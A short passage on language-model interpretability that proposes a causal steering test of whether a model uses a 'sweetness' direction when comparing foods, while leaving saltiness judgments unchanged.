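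Kumar and colleagues' taste dimensions have not been tested this way, but they would be well suited to it. If the model uses the sweetness direction, moving the state for "cucumber" along it should make the model more likely to say cucumber is sweeter than carrot, and a larger move should have a larger effect. Its answers about saltiness should stay the same. The test would need many foods, because *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that the same change can have quite different effects on different inputs.
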